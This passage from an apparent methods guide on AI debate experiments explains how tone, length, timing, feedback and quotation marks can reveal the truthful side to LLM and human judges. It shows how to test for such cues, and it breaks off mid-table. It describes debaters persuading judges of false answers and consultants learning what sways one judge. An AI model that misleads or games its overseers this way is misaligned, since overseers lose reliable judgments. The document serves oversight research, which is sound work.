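Judges also have mistaken ideas about what honesty looks like, which can make a false argument more convincing. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one copy of a model explain the correct answer to a question neutrally and another argue for a false answer with emotion and no sign of doubt. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer (they can). Each copy wrote a single speech, without replying to the other, and a third copy chose between them. The researchers randomised the order of the speeches and repeated the experiment with five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

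The *confidence-weighted persuasion override rate* reflects both how often the judge picked the false answer and how confident it was when it did. Each verdict's combined confidence is the judge's stated confidence, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by a probability derived from the model's output. A judge that rated its confidence at 4 out of 5 and gave its answer a probability of 0.92 would have a combined confidence of 0.8 × 0.92, or 0.736. The rate is the sum of combined confidence on the wrong verdicts divided by the sum on all verdicts. If a judge were wrong on 30 of 100 questions with a combined confidence of 0.8 on each, and right on the other 70 with 0.6 on each, its plain error rate would be 30%, but its weighted rate would be 24 ÷ (24 + 42), or about 36%.

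Every model sometimes chose the forceful false answer, often with high confidence. Confidence was usually lower on wrong verdicts, but the largest exception was Phi-4 (14 billion parameters), whose stated confidence was nearly as high when it was wrong. Most models were also misled more on the benchmark's ordinary questions than on its deliberately tricky ones.

Agarwal and Khanna varied the word limit for speeches from 30 to 300, and most judges had their lowest weighted error rate at around 90 to 120 words. With longer speeches, the rate rose again for some models and stayed low for Phi-4. Both speakers always had the same limit, so these results don't show that a long false argument beats a short true one. Khan and colleagues provide better evidence that length itself persuades. They held a tournament between debaters writing about 100, 200 or 300 words, and their GPT-4-Turbo judge tended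 to prefer the longer speeches, including over shorter, more truthful ones. A speaker could therefore benefit from padding a weak case, which is one reason experimenters set word limits.

Tone may not explain all the errors in the TruthfulQA experiment, because the false answers were popular misconceptions and the judge may have believed some of them from the start. A comparison in which both speakers wrote neutrally would help separate the appeal of a falsehood from the effect of style. The true side was also at a disadvantage because its instructions ruled out persuasion, so the results are no guide to a debate in which both sides are trying to win.

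In this design, a misleading cue could also easily become a helpful one. Forcefulness always marked the false answer, so a judge who understood this could have scored 100% without knowing anything about sharks, while one who always believed the forceful speaker would have scored zero. In the earlier formula, *u* × (*c* − *a*), *c* is 1 for the first judge and 0 for the second. A model fine-tuned on a few hundred of these transcripts with the correct answers attached might switch from trusting forcefulness to distrusting it, which would greatly raise its accuracy without making it any better at judging arguments.

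Human judges can be misled by cues that seem more reasonable. Michael and colleagues found that judges usually turned against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie. But in 8% of the human debates that judges got wrong, or about two debates, the debater caught saying something false was the one with the correct answer. Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge in 8% as well, and a debate could fall into both categories.

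### When a weak false argument is a leak

Debate relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, arguments for false answers should be worse on average, so finding weak ones does not obviously reveal a flaw in the experiment.

One can argue that a judge who hasn't read the story recognizes the true answer by the weakness of the argument for the false one. The story contains passages that contradict a false answer, and the debater defending it has to ignore them or explain them away. A judge who notices that this debater never answered the strongest opposing quotation is weighing the arguments, as the experimenter intended. If the experimenter removed every such weakness, the judge would have no way to tell a true answer from a false one, and the experiment's design would make debate fail.

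Some weaknesses, however, come from the model's training rather than the story. GPT-4, for example, gave away the other answer when asked for a summary. A system without that training could defend the same false answer about the same story without giving away the other one. Accuracy that comes from such habits measures how honest the current model is.

Tells that reveal what a debater believes are a harder case. An overseer would be glad to know what an AI system believes, even from its tone, so such a tell would be useful while it lasted. But training a debater to win rewards it for hiding the tell, and the judge might not notice when the tell stopped working. An experimenter can value the tell for detecting lies without counting it as evidence that debate works.

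Both arguments depend on whether the weakness comes from the answer or from the speaker. One test is whether the difference would remain if someone argued the false side as skilfully as possible. The table applies this test to the cues in this section.

| Cue on the false side | Likely cause | Could a more skilful speaker remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concedes, or gives away the other answer | Honesty training | Yes, by denying that the other answer has any support |
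| Sounds hesitant | Honesty training or disbelief | Yes, since a change of tone needs no evidence |
| Quotes very little | Poor searching, or little to quote | Yes, by quoting passages that prove little |
| Uses quotations that don't support its claim | Poor searching, or little to quote | Partly, if the story has passages that can be misread |
| Leaves the opponent's best quotation unanswered | Poor arguing, or no good answer | Only if another plausible reading exists |

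The last two rows depend on the question as well as the speaker, so reading a transcript won't always settle them. An experimenter can also run the test by giving the false side a better speaker while keeping the questions and the correct side's speaker the same. Suppose a judge who would score 50% without help is right in 85% of debates when the false side has an ordinary speaker and in 70% when it has the best one available. Then 15 points of the judge's original 35-point gain depended on weak lying, and the other 20 are an advantage of truth that the better speaker couldn't overcome.

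The 70% is pessimistic because only the false side has been improved. The experimenter should therefore improve the correct side by the same method. If accuracy then recovers to 80%, the improved correct side has made up most of the loss. If it stays at 70%, extra skill helps the false side more than the correct one.

The published experiments have mostly improved both sides together, and their results favour debate. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges were 78% accurate when GPT-4 argued both sides and 84% accurate when skilled people did, although the difference is not statistically significant. In the tournament run by Khan and colleagues, models that were more persuasive overall had a larger advantage when they argued for the correct answer. We would expect that advantage to shrink if debate worked only because the false side argued clumsily. It did shrink in consultancy, where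 better speakers made judges less accurate. A plausible reason is that a consultant has no opponent to quote the passages they hide.

However, experiments can only test arguments for false answers that are as skilful as anyone has managed so far. Choosing the best of 16 speeches doesn't produce a strategy that the model would never generate, and models trained for honesty may not generate the most effective lies. People are less reluctant to lie, and Michael and colleagues gave their debaters, most of them from a university debate team, a reason to try by ranking them separately on their results with correct and false answers. Even so, the researchers acknowledge that their dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily. Such failures are hard to find afterwards, because someone has to think of a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed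 it and whether the honest debater could have answered it.

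## Keeping style, timing and feedback from revealing the answer

Experimenters should remove differences between the two sides that the experiment itself creates or worsens, such as an instruction that only the false side receives, a speech that the software cuts short, or a long wait before a lie.

### A false answer worth defending

The first control is the choice of questions, because debaters concede less often when the false answer is plausible. Khan and colleagues found MMLU, a collection of exam questions, less suitable than QuALITY. Defending a wrong answer to an MMLU question often requires a faulty proof, and debaters tended to concede or point out their own errors.

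The most tempting wrong answer is sometimes arguably right. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had rated as unambiguous. They also read the questions for human judges and removed those that made no sense with two options, such as ones with the answer "all of the above". Even careful filtering leaves some doubtful cases. In the study by Michael and colleagues, debaters who had read the whole story rated the two answers as equally defensible 10% of the time, and the official answer as worse 3% of the time. Frequent concessions suggest that the false answers are too weak, while a false answer is too strong if people who know the story reject the official one.

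### The same instructions and the same help

Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same prompt, except for the answer each had to defend. They had also tried separate prompts, with tips on deception for the false side. Judges were more accurate with the separate prompts, but usually because the false side admitted that it was defending the wrong answer.

Choosing prompts by judge accuracy therefore tends to favor prompts that cause concessions. Khan and colleagues instead chose the prompts whose debaters won most often across both sides, a measure that falls when a debater concedes. Suppose a debater wins 60% of debates against a fixed opponent when it has the correct answer and 40% when it has the false one, an average of 50%. If a new prompt makes it concede in a tenth of the debates where it has the false answer, its win rate in those debates drops to 36% and its average to 48%. But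 when copies of this debater argue against each other, the same concessions raise judge accuracy to 73% if it was 70% before.

Identical prompts also have a drawback, because the debater defending the false answer may need coaching that its opponent doesn't. The experimenter can put advice about handling awkward evidence into both prompts, as long as the wording doesn't imply that the debater's assigned answer is false.

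Prompts need rechecking after every change. When Khan and colleagues reworded a small part of their consultant prompt, the consultant conceded on an extra 3% of the questions. Some prompt changes that worked with Claude models failed with GPT models. Claude 2.1 conceded less often when the debater began with a message confirming its assigned answer.

Both sides also need the same amount of optimisation. In some of their experiments, Khan and colleagues had a critic model comment on each draft, and the debater then revised it. The false side was more likely to mention the critique in its revised speech, and a judge could easily have learned to use that as a cue. Khan and colleagues therefore told debaters not to mention the critique and discarded drafts containing the word "critique".

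Discarding drafts can make the optimisation unequal again. If each side starts with 16 drafts and the filter removes eight from the false side and none from the correct side, the false side's best speech is chosen from half as many candidates. The experimenter should keep generating drafts until both sides have the same number of usable ones, and record how many each side lost. Refusals can cause a similar imbalance. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise its argument, and Khan and colleagues then used the unrevised version. If most refusals came from the false side, fewer of that side's arguments were revised.

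### Length and format

Word limits stop a judge from rewarding a speaker for writing more. Khan and colleagues noticed the problem when revised speeches won more often but were also much longer, so they couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved. They then ran a tournament between shorter and longer speeches, which confirmed that the judge preferred longer ones.

Asking for a given length isn't enough to control it, because Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than requested. Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100 words and rejected speeches outside the range of 70 to 150. Consultants, who had no opponent, had a target of 200 words and a range of 140 to 300. The program generated three candidates for every speech it needed. If too few had an acceptable length, it filled the gap with rejected speeches, trimming any that were too long and adding a visible note to say so.

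That note could become a cue if one side overran more often. The range also allows one debater to write twice as much as the other, so a judge's preference for length could still affect the verdict. A narrower range reduces this risk but means discarding more speeches. If the lengths of a model's speeches are normally distributed with a mean of 110 words and a standard deviation of 20, about 95% fall between 70 and 150 words but only 38% between 100 and 120. The narrower range would require an average of about 2.6 attempts per accepted speech instead of just over one. Comparing the average length of correct and false speeches shows whether the wider range is good enough.

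Tight limits might also remove evidence that the judge needs. In one experiment with human judges, Khan and colleagues compared speeches of 80 to 110 words with speeches of 300 to 350. Accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92% across all their human experiments with GPT-4 models, so the shorter limit can't have reduced accuracy much. But both speakers in a debate had the same limit, so the experiment doesn't show whether people favour the longer of two unequal speeches.

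A program should also standardize formatting by putting both speeches into one template, removing bold type and bullet points or allowing them to both sides, and stripping out everything except the speech. The debaters in Khan and colleagues' study planned in a scratchpad that neither the judge nor the opponent saw. If the software lets even one line of such planning through, the judge may see the false side admit that its answer is wrong. Searching the finished transcripts for leftover tags and phrases from the prompt will catch most of these failures.

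### Checking quotations

The marks that show whether a quotation is genuine can become a cue. Khan and colleagues' program ignored punctuation and capital letters but otherwise required an exact match, so a debater who changed one word got the same "unverified" mark as one who made up the whole passage.

Khan and colleagues tested whether model judges paid attention to the marks by altering transcripts of debates on 150 questions. With the first version of the judge's prompt, accuracy was about the same whichever side's quotations they marked as unverified. They then rewrote the prompt to explain the system and stress that only verified quotations deserved trust. With the new prompt, accuracy was high when the false side's quotations were marked as unverified and low when the correct side's were.

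The new prompt made the judge reject invented evidence, as intended. But it also meant the marks could decide debates, so any difference in how carefully the two sides copy text will affect accuracy. An experimenter can prevent this by rejecting every speech that contains an unverified quotation, whichever side wrote it, so that the judge never sees these marks. This requires more attempts, and the false side may need more of them, so the experimenter should count rejections by side here too.

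### Rewriting both sides in one style

A more drastic control is to have a separate model rewrite every speech in the same plain style. This can remove hesitation, forcefulness, favourite phrases and other habits that might identify a speaker, so it is especially attractive when different models debate each other. It can't hide a concession, because that is part of the speech's content.

The rewriter shouldn't be told which answer is correct, and it should see only one speech at a time so that it can't copy points from the opponent's speech. It should leave quotations unchanged. A program can replace each quotation with a numbered placeholder before the rewrite, then restore the original words and check that no quotation is missing.

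The main danger is that the rewriter changes the argument. Suppose a debater writes, "The captain perhaps burned the letter, since the grate was still warm." If the rewriter removes "perhaps" to make the tone neutral, a cautious inference becomes a firm claim. The hedge may have revealed which side was truthful, but it also accurately reflected the strength of the evidence.

A rewriter can also repair a weak argument. If a debater quotes an irrelevant passage without explaining it, the rewriter may add a sentence connecting the passage to the answer, and the judge then loses a good reason for doubt. A rewriter trained on the story may even correct a false claim. This could happen with QuALITY, because Michael and colleagues think GPT-4's training data probably included the public-domain stories they used.

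A person or second model that hasn't been given the correct answer can find such changes by listing the claims in the original and rewritten versions and comparing them. The experimenter then counts lost, added and strengthened claims separately for each side. If the rewriter drops a claim from 4% of correct speeches and 12% of false ones, the difference favors the correct side and may by itself raise accuracy.

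A fall in accuracy after rewriting is hard to interpret without these counts. If accuracy drops from 80% to 72%, the judge may have lost a cue, or the rewriter may have dropped evidence. If the rewriting happens after the debate, a debater may be left attacking words that no longer appear in the opponent's speech. Rewriting after each speech avoids this because both debaters and the judge read the same version, but any mistake by the rewriter then affects the rest of the debate.

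### Hiding how long a speaker took

In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, the dishonest debater often took longer to write. The researchers therefore withheld each round's speeches from the judge until both debaters had submitted theirs, with some extra waiting as the only drawback. The judge could tell how long the round had taken, but not which debater had caused the delay.

This solution doesn't work for consultancy, because the judge waits for only one speech. Suppose consultants take an average of five minutes when their answer is correct and eight when it is false, both with a standard deviation of three minutes. If the times are normally distributed, a judge who labels replies slower than six and a half minutes false and the rest correct will be right 69% of the time. Averaging the times of four independent replies raises this to 84%. A judge could therefore do very well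 without reading the replies, which would make the comparison with debate unfair.

The experimenter can keep response times from revealing the answer by releasing every consultant's reply after the same interval, one longer than almost any reply takes. Timestamps, typing indicators and notifications must not reveal how long the reply really took. To check the system, the experimenter can compare the delays that judges actually saw for consultants defending correct answers and those defending false ones.

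When the debaters are language models, response times can also reveal the answer, for instance if the software keeps asking for new drafts until the false side stops conceding. Khan and colleagues avoided this in their static protocols by generating the whole transcript before the judge opened it. In their interactive protocols, where the judge could ask questions, each new round typically took 30 to 60 seconds to generate. A fixed wait of a little over a minute would hide most of that variation.

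### Whether judges learn the correct answers

Feedback helps people become better judges, but it can also teach them bad habits. A judge who learns the correct answer after each session may get better at spotting gaps in arguments, but may also learn to treat sounding nervous as a sign of lying.

Michael and colleagues showed judges the correct answer every time because they wanted to study debate between well-practised people and could collect only a limited number of sessions. They note that a real system for overseeing AI may not have this feedback. Their results therefore come from judges who could learn how particular debaters and models behaved, partly through group meetings about GPT-4's weaknesses.

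Khan and colleagues gave judges feedback only during the first week, when each judge answered 24 questions divided equally among four protocols. These questions came from an easier part of QuALITY, based on *Slate* magazine articles instead of science fiction. The judges never learned the answers to the hard questions in the main experiment. The researchers wanted to know whether people trained on easy questions with known answers could judge hard ones without being told the answers, as a real overseer would have to.

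Even 24 sessions may be enough to learn a strong cue. A cue that is right 80% of the time has a 91% chance of being right in at least 17 of them, compared with 3% for a cue that is right half the time. Using easier questions reduces this problem if their cues differ from those in the main experiment, but a habit of the model, such as an apologetic tone when it lies, could appear in both.

Selecting judges by their accuracy can have the same effect as feedback, because judges who have noticed a leak will get the best scores. Khan and colleagues reduced their group from 30 judges to 21 without using the answers to the hard questions, by removing people who often disagreed with the other judges or wrote poor explanations. This protects only partly against leaks, since judges who all use the same cue will agree with each other. But someone reading the explanations would notice one that mentions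 only a speaker's tone.

Judges who get no feedback may go on misunderstanding the task. For example, many of Khan and colleagues' judges misread the scoring system during training and thought they should always give the most confident answer possible. The researchers removed the score and had the judges practise with a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus. The game taught them to state probabilities properly without showing them more debates with the answers attached.

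If experimenters do give judges feedback, they should report accuracy by session number. Judges may improve over time by reasoning better or by learning which cues reveal the answer. Introducing an unfamiliar debater at the end can help separate these explanations, because knowing one model's habits should help less when judging another.

### One question per story

A judge who has already seen a debate about a story may know the answer to the next question about it. For example, someone who has learned that Pashkov framed the Cubans would need little help with a second question about his motives. Michael and colleagues let each person judge only one question per story, and discussed a story in their meetings only after everyone had finished with it.

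This rule uses up material quickly. Khan and colleagues had only 200 usable questions for human judges. Model judges don't remember earlier debates, so they could be given up to five questions per story, for a total of 691. Khan and colleagues also varied which protocol each human judge used for each question, so that no judge needed to see a question twice.

Asking the judge for probabilities before the first speech helps reveal prior knowledge. If these estimates become more confident and accurate during the experiment, information is probably passing between sessions.

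### Training a model to judge

A model judge that learns from transcripts labelled with the correct answers gets concentrated feedback, and it may learn from cues that no person would notice. Khan and colleagues found a more obvious cue in the human debates collected by Michael and colleagues. The human judge's last message often said something like "I'm leaning towards A", and that answer was usually correct. A model could learn to copy the judge's leaning and ignore the debaters.

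Khan and colleagues removed that message before fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 samples. The judge's earlier messages remained and could still have contained hints. When they instead put example debates into a judge's prompt, they removed all the judge's messages. They also used equal numbers of examples in each answer order so that the model wouldn't learn to favour a position.

Two to four examples helped the stronger judges, and GPT-4-Turbo gained about 6 percentage points. The gain was about the same when Khan and colleagues used only debates human judges had got wrong. This is mild evidence that the model wasn't just learning the cues people relied on, since those cues would often have pointed to the wrong answer in these debates. Fine-tuning on the correct answers also improved GPT-3.5-Turbo, but fine-tuning it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it worse.

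Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a GPT-4-Turbo judge on human verdicts instead of correct answers. They used 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the two earlier studies, and trained the model to predict the human judge's choice and confidence. Roughly 10% of the human verdicts were wrong. Before training, the model was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although only half of them were arguing for the correct answer. Training made it more accurate and better calibrated.

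Michael and colleagues suggested that training a model judge on human verdicts might make it rely more on the debate, though they doubted this would fully solve the problem. A simple calculation supports their doubt. Suppose a cue identifies the correct answer 80% of the time, and human judges ignore it but are right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated to the cue, it still matches their verdicts 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). A model that finds the arguments hard to follow can therefore learn the cue from human verdicts almost as easily as from the correct answers.

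It is safer to train the judge on different debaters from those it will later assess. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge without transcripts from their own debaters, and they removed test questions about stories that appeared in the training transcripts. The separation wasn't complete, because their debaters had first learned to imitate speeches from the same two studies as the judge's training transcripts and may have picked up some of the same habits.

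### Training debaters against a flawed judge

Once debaters train to win, any cue that sways the judge becomes worth producing. In the method used by Arnesen and colleagues, the model writes two speeches for the same side, and the judge's confidence in that side at the end serves as the reward. If the two speeches earn average rewards of *r*₁ and *r*₂, training pushes the model to prefer the first with probability

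1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γ(*r*₁ − *r*₂))),

where γ controls how strongly a difference in reward counts. Arnesen and colleagues set it to 10 for consultancy. Suppose two speeches contain the same evidence, but one has a confident tone that raises the judge's confidence from 50% to 60%. The model then learns to prefer the confident speech with a probability of 73%, although it is no better as an argument.

The reward doesn't depend on which answer is true, so both sides learn to sound confident, and a confident tone no longer indicates the correct side. In the earlier example of 100 items, where following a cue raised the judge's accuracy from 70% to 85%, accuracy would fall back to 70%.

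Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters and consultants from Llama3-8B, a small open model. The table compares the versions before and after this reward-based training.

| | Debaters | Consultants |
|---|---|---|
| How often they won, before and after | 31% → 67% | 36% → 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | Rose by 4 points | No clear change |
| Amount of quoted text | Rose by 96% | Fell by 70% (barely significant) |
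| Correlation with win rates from an untrained GPT-4o judge | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The consultants became more convincing without making the judge more accurate. By the end, 98% of the text quoted in their second speeches repeated quotations from the first. Their success also carried over poorly to GPT-4o. Arnesen and colleagues take this as a sign that the consultants had learned what appealed to one judge.

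The debaters seem to have improved, but the correlation of 0.98 doesn't rule out that both judges are responding to the same cue. The correlation is across successive versions from one training run, and the two judges come from the same company and may have similar preferences. Both might prefer speeches with more quotations, for instance, regardless of their content. The 4-point rise in accuracy counts against this explanation, because a trick that helped both sides equally shouldn't make the judge more accurate. But the rise would be consistent with a cue that the correct side could produce more easily.

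An experimenter should therefore correct known biases before training starts, for example by enforcing the word limit on every speech that earns a reward. Comparing the training judge with people and with a model from another company can reveal unexpected biases. A win rate that rises only with the training judge is a warning sign of such a bias. Michael and colleagues also recommend adding new human judgments throughout training, since debaters may find weaknesses in the judge that weren't visible in its first training transcripts.

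## Testing whether a judge's accuracy depends on cues

A cue that reveals the truthful side inflates a judge's accuracy only if the transcripts contain it and the judge uses it. These two conditions need separate tests. A classifier can search the transcripts for such a cue without a judge. Testing whether the judge uses it requires the judge's verdicts and, ideally, an experiment that changes the cue but not the argument.

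### Predicting the answer without the argument

The *cue-only baseline* is the accuracy of a classifier that is given the cues but not the content of the arguments. If the classifier picks the correct side more often than chance in debates it wasn't trained on, the cues leak information about which side is correct.

The method comes from research on natural language inference, a task in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, which should not be enough to determine the label. The classifier was right 67% of the time on SNLI, one of the main datasets, where always giving the most common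 label would have scored 34%. On MultiNLI, which draws on more varied texts, it scored 52% to 54%, against a baseline of 35%.

The clues came from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They saw a premise and had to write one sentence for each label. Negating the premise is a quick way to contradict it, so words like "nobody" and "never" became signs of contradiction. For neutral hypotheses, workers could quickly add a purpose, such as "to catch a stick", which made those sentences longer. Poliak and colleagues found similar biases in several datasets in the same year. *HypoNLI* (2020) traces the problem to giving people a label and asking for a sentence to fit it.

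Debate experiments do much the same when they assign a speaker an answer to argue for. Language models leave such clues too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers could predict labels from model-written hypotheses alone. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models may share some habits. Changing the debater model may therefore not remove a cue.

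### Building the classifier

For a debate experiment, the procedure has five steps.

1. For each side, count the words, punctuation marks, hedges ("perhaps", "might"), quotations and repeated quotations.
2. Call the two sides A and B at random, and subtract B's counts from A's.
3. Train a logistic regression to predict from these differences whether A is the correct side.
4. Test it on debates about stories that were not in the training data.
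5. Repeat with different stories held back, until every debate has been in the test set once.

Splitting the training and test data by story matters most if the classifier also takes text as input. If it is trained on one debate about Pashkov and the Cubans and tested on another about the same story, it can score well just from having learned which answer the word "scapegoat" went with.

The experimenter can look for cues that nobody thought to count by masking the content words in the speeches before giving them to the classifier. "The captain perhaps burned the letter" becomes "The NOUN perhaps VERB the NOUN". The experimenter should also remove quotations, since they contain the evidence. Some legitimate information will remain after masking. For example, a speaker with little support may write "the story never says" more often, and the word "never" then reflects a real gap in the case.

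If the masked text reveals a leak, a simpler classifier may show what it consists of. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a logistic regression that used only single words and negation to predict which hypotheses would make a hypothesis-only model more than 70% confident. It was right over 78% of the time on new hypotheses. Whether that is a good result depends on how many of them had this effect. If 70% did, predicting it every time would be right 70% of the time.

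### Reading the result

Suppose the classifier picks the correct side in 232 of 400 debates, or 58%, where guessing would give 50%. The standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 400), or about 2.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 63%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this result (p ≈ 0.002).

This calculation treats the debates as independent. If there are four debates per story and results within a story have a correlation of 0.1, the interval widens slightly, to between 52.5% and 63.5%. A permutation test doesn't require guessing the correlation. The experimenter tosses a coin for each story to decide whether to swap the labels "correct" and "false" in all its debates, retrains the classifier, and repeats this a thousand times. The p-value is the share of runs that reach 58%.

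Trying many sets of cues and reporting only the best one produces false evidence of leaks. With 20 independent, uninformative sets, the expected accuracy of the best one on 400 debates is nearly 55%. The experimenter should choose the sets in advance or confirm the best set's result on new debates.

A classifier could reach 58% accuracy because a faint cue is present in every debate, or because the false side concedes in 16% of debates and there is no cue in the others (0.16 + 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.58). Checking accuracy among the classifier's most confident predictions distinguishes these cases.

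A score near 50% shows only that this classifier detected no cues. To test which cues it can detect, the experimenter can plant one, for instance by adding "perhaps" to the false side's speeches in a fifth of the debates, and check whether the score rises.

*SEA-NLI* (2026) reports that two language models had F1 scores between 21% and 29% on its dataset about Southeast Asian cultures when they saw only the hypotheses. The paper compares this with a random baseline of 33.3% and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple clues. But a model that can't see the premise may reasonably answer "neutral" almost every time. If the three labels are equally common, always answering "neutral" gives a macro-F1 of only 17%, even though a third of the answers are right. The low scores may therefore reflect overuse of one label rather than a lack of clues. A classifier trained on hypotheses with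 their labels would be a better test, because it could learn clues that a model not trained on the dataset might miss.

### Comparing the judge's verdicts with the cues

A quick way to test whether a judge depends on cues is to compare its accuracy on the debates the cue-only classifier got right with its accuracy on those the classifier got wrong. Gururangan and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for three leading inference systems. The best system was right on 93% of the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, but on only 73% of the others. They concluded that the systems relied heavily on the cues.

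Suppose that in the example above the judge is right in 86% of the 232 debates where the cues point to the correct side and in 72% of the 168 where they point to the false side. Overall accuracy is then 80%. Weighting the two groups equally, as if the cues pointed each way equally often, gives 79%, so by this estimate the leak added only about one percentage point.

The 14-point gap might not come from the cues. The false side may hedge most when the story gives it least support, and those debates would be easy even without the hedging. Dropping the debates where the classifier was right doesn't solve this, because it leaves only debates where the cues mislead. Gururangan and colleagues give the example of deleting every contradiction that contains "no", which makes the word a sign of the other two labels. They suggest balancing cues across labels instead.

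A regression can consider several cues at once. Its outcome is whether the judge chose the answer listed first. Let *C* be +1 if that answer is correct and −1 if it is false, and let *D* be the first side's count of some cue minus the second side's. For judge *j* and question *q*, the log-odds of choosing the first answer are

α + *a*ⱼ + (β + *b*ⱼ + *u*_q) × *C* + γ × *D*.

With more than one cue, each gets its own γ and *D*. The example values below are invented, and *D* counts hedges.

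| Coefficient | What it measures | Example value | Meaning of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Preference for the first place | 0.2 | The judge picks the first answer 55% of the time if nothing else favours either side |
| β | Pull of the correct answer when the cues are equal | 1.0 | The judge is right about 73% of the time |
| γ | Effect of one extra hedge | −0.1 | A speaker with three more hedges wins 43% of otherwise even debates |

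If the correct answer is first and its speaker uses three fewer hedges than the opponent, the log-odds are 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.5, and the judge chooses it 82% of the time. If its speaker instead uses three more hedges than the opponent, the judge chooses the correct answer 71% of the time.

The remaining terms let judges differ in how strongly they prefer the answer listed first (*a*ⱼ) and in skill (*b*ⱼ), and let questions differ in difficulty (*u*_q). Difficulty belongs inside the brackets because an easy question makes the judge more likely to choose the correct answer, wherever it is in the list.

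Michael and colleagues used a simpler model, which uses the protocol and the judge's identity to predict whether the judge is right. For an average judge, the log-odds of being right were 1.8 in human debates and 0.7 lower in human consultancies (p = 0.049), or accuracies of about 86% and 75%. The advantage of debate remains after adjusting for who was judging, but the model doesn't include cues, so it can't show whether they contributed to it.

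To estimate how much accuracy depends on a cue, the experimenter can use the fitted regression to predict accuracy twice, once with the real values of *D* and once with *D* set to zero, and compare the two predictions. Comparing β before and after adding the cue is less reliable, because adding any variable that predicts the verdict to a logistic regression usually changes β, even if that variable is unrelated to the truth.

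If a cue always coincides with the truth, no regression can separate the two. In Agarwal and Khanna's TruthfulQA experiment, the forceful speaker was always wrong, so *C* and *D* would carry the same information.

### When adjustment removes evidence

The correct side often has more verified quotations because the story supports it. Adjusting for the number of quotations may therefore remove some of the effect of real evidence, even though that number can also be a cue.

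Take an invented set of 100 debates with a judge who never counts quotations and only considers what they say.

| Verified quotations | Debates | Judge right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct side has more | 60 | 54 |
| Equal numbers | 20 | 12 |
| False side has more | 20 | 6 |
| **Total** | **100** | **72** |

The judge reached all 72 correct verdicts by reading the evidence, but an experimenter who compares only debates in which both sides use the same number of quotations will report an accuracy of 60% and attribute the other 12 points to counting quotations. The number of quotations depends on how much evidence there is, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect of the evidence.

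Leaving the variable out has the opposite drawback, because a judge who only counts quotations will then seem to be weighing their content. Reporting both analyses shows how much the result depends on this choice. A reader who knows the story could provide a better measure by marking which quotations support the speaker's claim. The experimenter could then treat the number of irrelevant quotations as a cue and adjust for it with less risk.

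The same difficulty applies to style. *Winning on the Merits* (Wang, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2017) studied 118 public debates between human experts, each won by the side that gained the most audience votes. A classifier using linguistic features, such as pronouns, hedges and emotional words, predicted the winner 66% of the time. Adding an estimate of how strong each side's topics were raised this to 74%. The debates had no known correct answers, so the 66% measures how well style predicts the audience's verdict, not whether it reveals the truth.

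It also doesn't show that speakers won those debates because of their style. Wang and colleagues found that speakers used "we" and expressed negative emotion more often when their topics were strong, and used "you" and positive language more often when their topics were weak. In a regression that included only the pronouns, their coefficients would include the effect of topic strength.

### Changing the style and keeping the case

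An experimenter can avoid this confusion by changing the cue directly. If judges choose a side less often after the experimenter adds hedges to its speeches without changing the evidence, the hedges caused the change. The experimenter has to add hedges to the correct side as often as to the false side, or the added hedges will hint at which side is correct.

Replacing the whole speaker does not isolate the effect of cues. When Suttle and Lillis varied the quality of the advocates in their legal cases, they changed what the arguments said as well as how they sounded, so they needed further experiments to separate legal content from rhetorical form.

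Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test with human judges of AI debates, using the detective stories from the discussion of speaking order. Each debate has six speeches, in which both sides lay out facts, then argue, then rebut. For each of four stories, they generated one plain debate, then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to include one of four kinds of rhetorical manipulation. They kept the other side's speeches word for word.

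- *Anchoring*: the speaker keeps returning to one fact from the opening as the standard for judging everything else.
- *Fallacy*: the speaker relies on one of seven fallacies, such as a straw man or a false dilemma.
- *Jargon*: the speaker describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms.
- *Verbosity*: the speaker makes a longer case by adding a second supporting reason.

Each of the four kinds of manipulation appeared on either side in two versions, so every story had one plain debate and 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 manipulated ones, for a total of 68 debates across four stories. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of the 400 people who completed the study, nearly all for reading too fast. The remaining 369 judged one debate each; 297 judged a manipulated debate and 72 judged a plain one.

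The regression resembles the one above, with fewer terms. The log-odds of choosing side A, which always spoke first, are α + β*X*, where *X* is +1 if side A has the manipulation, −1 if side B has it and 0 if neither does. The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366. Liu and colleagues converted β to a shift in probability,

½ × [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)],

where σ turns log-odds into a probability. This gives ½ × (69.3% − 52.0%), or 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002).

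| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% interval | p | p, corrected for four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 | 0.315 |
| Fallacy | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 | 0.401 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 | 0.401 |
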